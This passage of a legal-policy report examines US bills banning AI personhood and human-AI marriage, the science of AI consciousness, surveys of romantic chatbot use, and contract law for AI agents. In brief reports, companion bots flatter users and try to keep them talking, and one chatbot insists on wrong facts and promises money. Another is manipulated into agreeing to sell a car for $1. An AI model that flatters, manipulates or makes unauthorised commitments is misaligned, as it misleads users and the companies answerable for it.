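*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, contrasts recent proposals for it with the work of Christopher Stone, the law professor who argued in 1972 that trees should have standing in court. Stone wanted the law to help change how people think about nature, and his argument did not depend on trees having any human or moral quality. The case for AI personhood usually depends on what the system itself can do or feel, so a legislator can consistently accept either argument and reject the other.

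In the Idaho debates, Nichols said a Texas brothel had planned to give its robots workers' rights. Senator James Patrick said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". Liebman calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal and the debate a moral panic.

### Protecting people who grow attached to chatbots

Representative Michele Reneau, Pody's co-sponsor in Tennessee, pointed to "heartbreaking incidents" in which people had formed intense attachments to AI systems, some of which ended in suicide. Those deaths are a strong reason to regulate chatbots, but changing the definition of "person" does not regulate them, and companies can still sell the same AI companions to teenagers. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* calls the child-safety argument "particularly tenuous" for this reason.

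Some legislators have already proposed more direct options. Maynard's own HB 3544 would prohibit companies from offering human-like companion chatbots to minors and require age checks, with a narrow exception for therapeutic tools. Ohio's HB 524, which went to the same committee as HB 469, would ban AI models that encourage users to harm themselves or others. Courts could impose penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, and the money would go to the state's suicide and crisis hotline.

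Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, suggested that Ohio also require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human. Unlike a definition in the state code, this reminder would reach users during the conversation.

Steinhauser argued that HB 469's marriage ban would stop a chatbot from making medical or financial decisions as someone's spouse. This is a better argument, but it supports only that part of the bill.

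### Keeping AI from gaining power over people

Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's law, said that groups such as the World Economic Forum were pushing to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures". Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) looked at the news stories that the bill's supporters had cited, including one about an AI system with a non-voting seat on a company board and another about an AI system with a recording contract. In both cases, humans still made all the important decisions.

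Other sponsors share the fear but not the conspiracy theory. Nichols said in Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) that "once the monster becomes the master", that is very hard to reverse. Claggett wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*. Reneau mentioned chatbots on election ballots and robot chief executives.

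This is the best of the five reasons, because it concerns what legal personhood would actually give an AI system. Even AI Frontiers accepts that a highly capable system could use property, contracts and companies to build wealth and political influence. It adds that a single company could create very large numbers of digital "persons". People would also find it harder to take back property that an AI system owned than property it managed for an owner, because the law would protect the system's title.

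Still, AI Frontiers points out that a powerful enough AI system might gain wealth and influence even if a ban denies it legal status. Election law can address Reneau's worry about ballots, since corporations are legal persons and still cannot vote or hold office. AI Frontiers would prefer narrow bans on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. Some scholars think an AI system would have more reason to obey the law if it had property to lose.

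### Declaring that AI is not conscious

None of the four enacted laws contains a non-sentience clause, a declaration that AI systems are not conscious or self-aware. HB 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state", and Missouri's HB 1769 uses nearly the same words. Claggett said he was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", and added that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human.

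The donkey example supports only half of his bill, because a talking donkey would not be human but might well be conscious, as ordinary donkeys presumably are.

Law creates legal personhood, so if Ohio's legislature says that an AI system is not a legal person, it is not one in Ohio. But the legislature can't decide whether the system feels anything. If engineers someday built a system that could suffer, a law would not change that.

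The clause may be a legal fiction, meaning that courts should treat AI systems as non-sentient whatever the facts. The words "for all purposes under the laws of this state" fit that reading. But a legal fiction normally has a use, as when treating a company as a person lets people sue it. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online commentary on the bill, notes that existing precedents on legal personhood do not directly discuss consciousness, so it is unclear which legal question the declaration would answer.

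The clause could matter if someone asked a court to treat an AI system as a natural person. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that many experts consider sentience or consciousness necessary, or even sufficient, for that status, and that there are no universally accepted scientific indicators of either. Without the clause, a judge might have to hear evidence about what the system experiences. Even then, the judge would have to reject the claim because HB 469 separately bans AI personhood.

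*Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (Alexander and Simon, 2025) makes the same point with animals. Nobody can marry an animal because animals are not legal persons, and legislators did not need to declare that animals have no feelings. The same approach would work for AI.

Legislatures sometimes write factual standards into law. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law on brain death, lists no scientific indicators, although Alexander and Simon praise it for having them and for being updated frequently. It leaves the tests to "accepted medical standards", which doctors can revise without asking a legislature. This strengthens the contrast with Ohio's HB 469, which has no test that an AI system could ever pass.

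### What researchers, developers and the public think

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 US adults chosen to represent the population. Respondents estimated how likely it was that AI systems with "subjective experience" would exist by various dates. The survey defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

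| Median probability that AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The Regulatory Review reports that the researchers estimated "25 to 30 percent" for the next decade, but the 30 percent came from the public. Individual answers varied widely, and most AI researchers do not study consciousness. The 1 percent figure also applies to the systems of early 2024, which were far less capable than today's.

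Even so, the survey weakens the sponsors' case. A declaration limited to the AI systems of 2024 would have matched what most respondents believed. But HB 469 would also cover every future system, and the median researcher thought such a declaration would more likely than not be false by 2100.

Developers disagree with one another. Anthropic describes the moral status of its model as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported that a model contains emotion-like representations that influence its behavior, but cautioned that this does not show that the model feels anything. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

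Both companies have a stake in whether AI systems are considered conscious. Critics suspect that firms use uncertainty about consciousness to deflect regulation, and a firm that denies its systems could be conscious avoids any duty to them.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents which rights and duties an AI system should have if they were confident it had subjective experience. Researchers and the public both gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights such as citizenship and voting, and "computing rights" such as access to energy and updates, though 49 percent of the public favoured computing rights, compared with 35 percent of researchers. Respondents were more willing to protect animals and the environment than AI systems, and they ranked AI systems closer to businesses.

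The public therefore seems to agree with the sponsors about citizenship and voting, but it may disagree with them about responsibility. Strong majorities of both groups said an AI system with subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions, whereas HB 469 would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable". However, the questions were about hypothetical conscious systems, so the answers do not measure support for banning personhood today.

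### Expiry dates, reviews and narrower wording

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, wrote the article in The Regulatory Review. He proposes a ten-year sunset clause and a review triggered by new science, and points out that Congress put sunset clauses in the PATRIOT Act. Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but he objects that the bills include no way to correct them if that changes.

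Rost also fears that declaring the question of AI consciousness closed will discourage research. His example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly concedes. The agency depended on Congress for its budget, whereas few people who study AI consciousness depend on the Ohio legislature for funding.

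A sunset clause suits a personhood ban, because whether AI persons would be useful is a policy question whose answer may change with the technology. It suits a clause declaring that AI is not sentient less well, because a vote every ten years would not make the declaration better founded. Leaving the declaration out would be simpler. The review trigger also has a practical weakness, because somebody would have to commission the scientific assessment and decide whether the science had "materially changed".

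Rost's model is the United Kingdom, where the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and lets a minister add other invertebrates. The Act also sets up a standing committee on animal sentience to examine government policy. Rost is wrong to say that the UK created this committee instead of legislating which species qualify. An AI law modelled on the Act would state the current position and name someone with the power to revise it.

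Alexander and Simon also complain that HB 469 defines AI too broadly. They ask whether a veteran with an AI-controlled bionic limb could still marry. The veteran almost certainly could, because the bill denies status to AI systems, not to people who use them. Their own suggestion, a ban on marriage with "text-based auto-regressive LLMs", is too narrow, since it might miss a companion that talks by voice and video.

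Scott testified that the definition would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation, and the Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* adds rules-based trading bots. After the November 2025 hearing, Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

Six people filed testimony on HB 469 that autumn, according to the committee records in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. Claggett, Steinhauser and Crisp supported the bill, and TechNet's David Edmonson opposed it. Scott and Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom registered as interested parties, without taking a side. None of the six represented a body that studies consciousness. But most of the public and most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 considered the views of neuroscientists and psychologists very important for judging whether an AI system has experiences.

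## Can a person marry an AI system?

No jurisdiction allows a person to marry an AI system, according to AI Frontiers. Marriage laws written long before chatbots already exclude AI systems, and bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would make the exclusion explicit. People do hold weddings with chatbots. These weddings are lawful but create no marriage, and both things would remain true under the bills.

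### Two people, capacity, consent and a licence

Marriage statutes in Wisconsin and Missouri describe marriage as a civil contract between parties who are legally able to make one. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party. The US Supreme Court also described marriage as a "two-person union" in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that opened marriage to same-sex couples.

Capacity means that each party is old enough, understands what marriage involves and is not already married. The usual minimum age is 18, which ChatGPT would not meet because it was released in November 2022. It would also be hard to treat a chatbot as single, because the same model plays the role of spouse for many other users.

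Consent to marriage has to be free. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, argues that a companion that cannot choose to leave is providing a service, not taking part in a relationship. The company behind a chatbot also controls its answers, and if an update can withdraw the chatbot's consent, it is doubtful that the chatbot ever gave any. Cheong quotes a ChatGPT user whose AI "husband" of ten months rejected the user for the first time after OpenAI changed the model.

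Couples also need a licence, issued by the probate court in Ohio, the recorder of deeds in Missouri and the county clerk in Wisconsin. Both applicants must identify themselves, and Wisconsin requires a birth certificate from each. A few states, including Texas and Colorado, recognise some marriages without a licence, but only between two people who have agreed to be married.

Joe Nicola, the state senator behind Missouri's bill, asks what would keep people from marrying an animal or a tree if they could marry a machine. "What's the standard?" he said to WIRED magazine (Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*). Opponents of same-sex marriage used to ask much the same question. A spouse must be a person who can consent, a standard that excludes trees and chatbots but never excluded same-sex couples.

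Cheong would bar AI systems from marriage even if they became far more capable, for three reasons. The first is that marriage joins two families, and an AI system has no family. This argument is weak, because two people without living relatives can marry. The second is that spouses owe each other support, and nobody can sue an AI system for failing to provide it. This holds only as long as AI systems own nothing. The third and most serious is that the company controlling the AI system could alter it during the marriage. Making the AI system a legal person would not by itself end that control.

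### What the three bills say

Ohio's HB 469 would bar AI systems from being a spouse or domestic partner, or holding "any personal legal status analogous to marriage", with a human or another AI system. Missouri's Senate Bill No. 1012 uses almost the same words. Wisconsin's AB 959 also names civil unions, according to MIX 108, a Minnesota radio station. None of the three has become law, though Nicola plans to file a similar bill in January 2027.

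The reference to domestic partners matters because several Ohio cities keep registries for unmarried couples, and a city could otherwise register a chatbot as a partner. The "analogous" wording would cover schemes like Colorado's designated beneficiary agreement, in which two people choose from a list of rights such as hospital visits and inheritance. It probably would not cover a document that grants a single power, such as permission to manage a bank account, although other parts of the bills might. The ban on marriages between AI systems has no obvious use at present.

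Ohio's and Missouri's bills add that any "purported attempt to marry" an AI system is void. A void marriage never legally existed, so no court needs to annul it. By contrast, a voidable marriage, such as one a spouse entered because of fraud, is valid until a court annuls it. Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for Ohio's legislature, likewise explains that an attempt to grant an AI system married status has no legal effect.

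Both marriage clauses treat a marriage to an AI system as void, but neither sets a penalty for the human partner, the officiant or the guests. If the Ohio bill passed, a person could still hold a wedding ceremony with a chatbot, but it would have no legal status, just like one held before.

### What changes after a symbolic wedding

Japan does not recognise marriages to AI personas or virtual characters, but some people hold wedding ceremonies with them. In the best-known recent ceremony, held in western Japan in October 2025, Yurina Noguchi married Klaus, a ChatGPT persona she had modelled on a video game character. She wore augmented-reality glasses and faced a smartphone on a small easel, according to *AI romance blooms as Japanese woman marries ChatGPT*, a Reuters report carried by NTV Kenya. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that her wedding planner runs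 at least one virtual-character wedding a month.

*The People Who Marry Chatbots* describes a 28-year-old man named Schroeder who held a ceremony with a ChatGPT persona after dating it for a year and a half. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, one of the four U.S. states that exclude AI from legal personhood.

Some businesses cater to people who want to marry an AI. In its guide to human-AI ceremonies, American Marriage Ministries, which certifies wedding officiants, suggests asking the AI to read a poem (Miami Herald). Parham found a platform called OpenVows that charges $15 for a "certificate of commitment" and advertises it as making a relationship "officially recognized". No US state recognises such a marriage, so buyers could easily be misled.

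Schroeder is still legally single and files his taxes that way. The federal government would treat him as single even if North Dakota let people marry AI systems, because the Respect for Marriage Act of 2022 recognises only marriages "between 2 individuals". Couples with one earner usually gain the most from filing jointly, so if the law did recognise AI spouses, a single person could get a tax cut by marrying one. Thakker (2025), on a Berkeley law journal's blog, is therefore wrong to say that joint filing does not matter for AI companions because they earn nothing.

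When someone dies without a will, their spouse normally inherits a large share or all of the estate. A chatbot inherits nothing, and the money goes to human relatives. A gift to the chatbot in a will would also fail, because the chatbot cannot own anything. Cheong suggests looking at pet trusts. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, and a judge cut the amount to $2 million. Someone who wanted a chatbot to keep running could leave money to a human trustee to pay the subscription, but the company could still close the service.

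Hospitals usually turn first to the spouse when a patient cannot make decisions and has not appointed anyone to make them. A chatbot does not count as a spouse, so the decision passes to relatives, who may never have accepted the relationship. Thakker asks whether a companion with intimate knowledge of the patient would be the best decision-maker. It might have a lot of information about what the patient wanted, but its answer could depend on which version of the model was running. Cheong proposes naming the companion in a power of attorney, but state laws generally require a medical decision-maker to be an adult human. A safer plan is to appoint a trusted friend and write down what treatment one would want.

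Spouses can also keep some of their conversations out of court. People who confide in a chatbot have no such privilege, even if they have exchanged vows with it, and a court can order the company that runs it to produce the records.

A symbolic wedding to a chatbot does not affect an existing marriage to a human. A man named Travis "wed" his Replika companion, Lily Rose, reportedly with his human spouse's blessing (Digital Trends). He did not commit bigamy, which requires a second marriage, or an attempt at one, with another person. Ending the relationship with the chatbot requires no divorce. If the human spouse objects to the relationship, the chatbot could still come up in a divorce case, for instance in a dispute over money spent on it. A divorced person who receives alimony would not lose it by "marrying" a chatbot, although remarrying a person often ends it.

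### How many people have AI partners?

These ceremonies leave no official record, so nobody knows how many have taken place. Surveys of romantic use of AI give very different results, mainly because their questions and respondents differ.

About half of US adults use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). Of the 5,119 adults in the centre's February survey, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, but only 4% for companionship (Shimabukuro, 2026).

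Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot for one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 9% of that group, or about 2.4% of adult internet users, had used one "for romantic chat" in the previous six months.

Younger people report chatting with romantic AI companions more. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and asked whether they had ever chatted with "a romantic AI companion that acts like a committed romantic partner". Fifteen percent said they did so often, including 17% of married respondents.

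Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) asked adults of all ages a broader question, and Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) asked about the future.

| Survey | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Use of chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Elon University, May 2026 | 4,031 US adult internet users | "Romantic chat" in the past six months | About 2.4% |
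| Verasight, November 2025 | 1,000 US adults | Ever felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot | 6% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Likely to consider AI as a romantic partner | 8% |
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | 2,431 partnered US adults aged 18–30 | Often chat with a romantic AI companion | 15% |

Probably a few percent of American adults, and a larger share of those in their twenties, use AI romantically. Willoughby and colleagues also cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Their own 15% may be too high, because they recruited from online panels, which tend to overstate unusual behaviour among young adults. Shimabukuro warns that people may instead under-report what they do with chatbots. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’*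 reported a counselling firm's figure of 28%, which is far higher than the other estimates.

*Secret Soulmates* also gives some reason to worry about human marriages. Among regular users, 30% said their partner did not know about their use, and use was associated with less stable relationships. The survey was done at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the chatbots damaged those relationships or unhappy partners turned to chatbots. Either way, a marriage ban would not affect these people, because they are chatting, not trying to register a marriage.

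### Regulating the chatbot instead

Companion-chatbot laws place duties on the companies that run the chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by 18 March 2026 and listed enacted laws in California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York, Utah and Washington. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not human. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors. California and New York also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Californians can sue a company that breaks the rules.

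Utah bans AI personhood and also has a 2025 law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising in their conversations. Wisconsin legislators tried both approaches on 29 January 2026, when they introduced AB 959 and a separate bill, AB 965, on AI systems that simulate humanlike relationships with children, with a penalty for violations. Seven of the nine representatives who introduced AB 959 also introduced AB 965, which failed in March (Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026) and *Assembly Bill 965* (2026)).

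The product laws are the better approach to the harm that sponsors describe most often, which is people becoming dangerously attached to chatbots. In Elon University's survey, 35% of companion users said their bot at times agreed with them too much, 27% said it seemed to want to keep them talking, and 15% said it made them feel less in touch with reality. A company can change all of these by redesigning the product, and a legislature can require it to.

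Reminders alone will probably do little for people like Schroeder, who already knows that his husband is a chatbot. Limits on designs that encourage dependence, and procedures for users in crisis, seem more promising. Some bills contain such limits, but many apply only to minors.

Nicola also believes in "biblical marriage" between a man and a woman and wants the law to reflect that. Product laws do not address that aim. A marriage clause would give him a statement of principle that AI systems are not spouses, but the ceremonies would continue.

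### A ban limited to marriage

AI Frontiers proposes a narrower law that would ban only human-AI marriages and the recognition of such marriages from other states or countries. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, similarly told WIRED that legislators should consider one right at a time, because whether an AI system should be able to open a bank account is a different question from whether it should be able to marry.

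The part about recognition would have the most effect. American states usually accept a marriage that was valid where it took place, unless it violates a strong public policy of their own. If another country someday let people marry AI systems, a judge in Ohio would probably refuse to recognise such a marriage, but would have to find legal grounds for refusing. A statute would settle the matter in advance, without declaring that AI systems are not conscious or deciding whether they could ever own property.

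If legislators take "marriage" literally, the proposal would still let a state offer civil unions with AI systems. Cheong opposes this, arguing that civil unions have usually been a step towards full marriage. Legislators who share that concern could copy the Ohio bill's wording on domestic partners and similar statuses without adopting the rest of the bill.

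## Can an AI system make a contract?

An AI system cannot be a party to a contract, because only a legal person can have legal obligations. But people and companies can make binding contracts through AI systems, and most US states have had statutes on this since the early 2000s. When a company's AI agent orders paper from a supplier, the contract is between the company and the supplier.

The same applies to deals that seem to be with the AI system itself. If a chatbot agrees to send a subscriber a report every Monday, it has no legal obligation to send it. The subscriber's contract is with the company that runs the chatbot, and the terms accepted when opening the account are unlikely to guarantee a Monday report.

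### The US rules on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, notes that the exception is New York.

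Under section 14 of UETA, two programs that count as "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, as when someone buys a book from a website. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that there is no contract because no human intended that particular deal. They explain in the official comments that the intention comes from programming and using the machine.

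Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was "the act of the person". According to the comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own. If a company's computer sends a purchase order in the company's name whenever stock runs low, the company has signed the order. The seller still has to prove that the order came from the company's system, so a buyer whose account was hacked can contest it.

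Under UETA, a party cannot object to a contract merely because a machine was involved in making it. Ordinary contract law still governs everything else, including what the terms mean and whether they are fair. A contract that would be unenforceable if two people had signed it on paper is also unenforceable if two AI agents negotiated it.

Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act has no test for when an action is attributable, so courts use state law. States that adopted UETA's official text can apply it in place of E-SIGN's main provisions. The federal Act therefore matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA.

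### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and can be sued for breaching it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law that courts often follow, concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The terms "electronic agent" and "AI agent" are therefore misleading to a lawyer.

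The difference between an agent and a tool can change who pays. Suppose a company tells a purchasing clerk to buy 100 chairs and the clerk buys 1,000. Because the clerk had no authority to do that, the order binds the company only if the company gave the seller reason to believe otherwise. Usually it did, by giving the clerk the job. If it did not, the seller can claim against the clerk. If software makes the same order, there is no question of whether it exceeded its authority, because it has none. The user is responsible for what it does and has to rely on the law of mistake to get out of the deal.

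Some scholars would apply the rules on authority to AI agents anyway. That would help users whose software did something outlandish but hurt sellers, who can rarely find out what a buyer told its software and could not recover money from the software itself. The existing rule seems fairer when both sides are businesses, since the user chose the AI agent and could have given it a spending limit.

The existing rule is based on an outdated view of software. In its 1999 comments on UETA, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assumed that an electronic agent works only within its preset programming and has "no independent volition of its own". But it also predicted programs that learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Someone who uses an AI agent today has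 usually not programmed it and cannot predict every step it will take, but they have still chosen to use it and given it the means to pay, which is enough under UETA.

### An order for 1,000 units instead of 100

Suppose a buyer tells an AI agent to order 100 units at under $50 each. The agent instead orders 1,000 at $48 each, and the seller's system accepts. The bill is $48,000 instead of $4,800.

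The buyer is initially bound to the whole order. Under section 14, the order forms a contract even though no human reviewed it, and section 9 attributes it to the buyer. The instruction to buy 100 does not change this, because the seller never saw it and contract law generally goes by what the parties communicated to each other rather than their private intentions.

Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, protects people who make a mistake when dealing with the other side's automated system. A customer who types an extra zero on a shopping site can cancel the order if the site offered no chance to correct the error. The customer must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

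The buyer in the example might have been able to cancel under that rule if they had typed 1,000 by hand, but they cannot use it because the AI agent made the error. The official comments call this a "system error" and leave it to other rules. The drafters protected humans because a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a machine may be unable to correct it before the goods ship. That reason applies equally to a buyer who learns of an AI agent's order only when the goods arrive.

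Another part of section 10 would help the buyer if the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If both had promised to check any order over $10,000, and only the buyer's system did so, the buyer could cancel if the seller's check would have caught the problem. This rule covers errors in transmission between the parties. In the comments' example, which uses almost the same numbers, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000. A court might distinguish that from an AI agent that wrote the wrong number in the first place.

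If neither rule applies, the law of mistake governs. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, another American Law Institute summary, lets a party cancel a contract over its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for that party, and was not a risk that party had to bear. It also requires either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

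A buyer would probably lose if the seller suspected nothing. Making a business pay an extra $43,200 is seldom unconscionable when the goods are normally priced and it can resell them. A court might also decide that the buyer accepted the risk by letting an AI agent place orders without a cap. A consumer facing ruin would have a better chance.

The buyer's position is much stronger if the seller knew about the mistake. A sales manager who realises that an order must be wrong and ships it quickly before anyone notices cannot expect a court to enforce the deal. It is also enough if the seller had reason to know. If a café that has bought 100 cups a month for three years suddenly orders 1,000, its supplier arguably has reason to suspect a mistake, though the café might just be opening new branches. With a new customer, the supplier has no past orders to compare, and $48 is an unremarkable price.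 Errors in quantity are therefore harder to escape than errors in price, which can be obvious, as when a television is on sale for $4.80.

What "knew" means is less clear when the seller's side is automated too. Singapore's highest court considered this question in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that the programs did only what they had been programmed to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. The firm's programmer had set the extreme price as a fallback but had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake, and the firm won. On that approach, a seller with a fully automated shop would rarely "know" of a buyer's error. The reasoning is harder to apply to a seller's AI agent whose replies nobody wrote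 in advance.

Even a buyer who is bound may not have to pay $48,000. If the buyer refuses 900 units before they ship, the seller can normally claim only its loss. If the seller can resell them at $45, that loss is $3 a unit, or $2,700, plus the cost of reselling. A seller with plenty of stock could instead claim the profit it would have made on the 900 units. The buyer may also have a claim against the company that supplied the AI agent, although such companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service.

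Any of these arguments requires evidence of what the buyer told the AI agent. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the large US arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR, presents a paper by the organisation's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. One of its questions is what happens when nobody can explain what an AI agent agreed to or on whose authority. Arbitrators have a commercial interest in such disputes, but a buyer with no record of the instruction would struggle to prove that the number was ever 100.

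### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt. It approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because those words might imply that a system has a will.

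The basic rules resemble UETA's, but the drafters wrote them with AI in mind and expressly covered "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on, such as a trading platform's rules. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This helps when one company builds an AI agent, another offers it on a platform and a third uses it to buy things.

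Under article 7, an action also does not stop being the user's merely because nobody expected it. The order for 1,000 units would therefore still be the buyer's. Under article 8, however, the seller could not rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

AI agents are well known to make mistakes, so a seller could use the first condition to argue that any buyer who uses one should expect some. A court would have to decide whether the buyer needed to foresee errors in general or this tenfold order in particular. The second reading is better because the first would protect hardly anyone who uses AI, even though UNCITRAL's guide describes AI systems as the article's main focus. Article 8 is optional because some drafters feared that it would interfere with countries' existing law on mistakes.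 A country that adopts it can keep that law as well.

No country is known to have enacted the Model Law. A status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September covers eleven of its older model laws but has no column for this one. More than 90 countries have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, though they have had almost thirty years to do so.

The rules may spread more easily as part of broader legal texts. In a May note, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) outlined a plan to merge six of its texts on electronic commerce into one, with a chapter that includes automated systems. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the model law as a way to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. The European Law Institute,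 an association of lawyers, also published model rules in 2025 on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

The US Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA, seems to be in no hurry to revise it. *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists seven new committees on subjects such as deed fraud and the custody of pets after divorce, but none on AI agents. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the acts that the commission approved or debated in July, and none of those deals with AI agents either. The omission is not serious, because UETA already does most of what the UN's text would do. But the commission could usefully extend the right to cancel in section 10 to consumers whose AI agents make the error.

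### Two chatbots that made promises

In the example, the AI agent acted for a buyer. Companies also use chatbots to talk to customers, and customers have tried to hold the companies to what the chatbots said.

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares for a flight to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that a passenger could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page where the airline said the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt booked and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused it.

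In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

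The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract to pay a refund, though commentators often cite the case as proof that a chatbot's promises bind the company. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind any other court.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case publicised in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university's campus. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was not, and suggested suing in that court. The user did so, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company behind the chatbot.

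The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person under Chinese law and so cannot declare an intention to be bound. It also held that the offer was not the company's, because the company had not used the chatbot to announce any such offer or agreed to be bound by whatever it generated, and the user had no good reason to think it had.

Both decisions rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate person, so the different outcomes are better explained by what each customer could reasonably believe. An airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, so a traveller can expect the answers to be right. A user has no similar reason to believe that a company would let its chatbot promise 100,000 yuan if it got the location of a campus wrong.

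An American court would probably have dismissed the Hangzhou claim too, but on different grounds. Under UETA, the chatbot's words would count as the company's, and the court would then ask whether a reasonable person would take them as a serious offer. In 1999 a federal court held that a Pepsi advertisement offering a fighter jet for seven million reward points was obviously a joke. The same reasoning would apply to the California car dealer whose chatbot agreed in 2023 to sell a user a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The user had instructed the chatbot to agree to anything, so it would be hard for him to claim that it misled him. The dealer did not hand over the car, and nobody sued.

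### Would a personhood ban get in the way?

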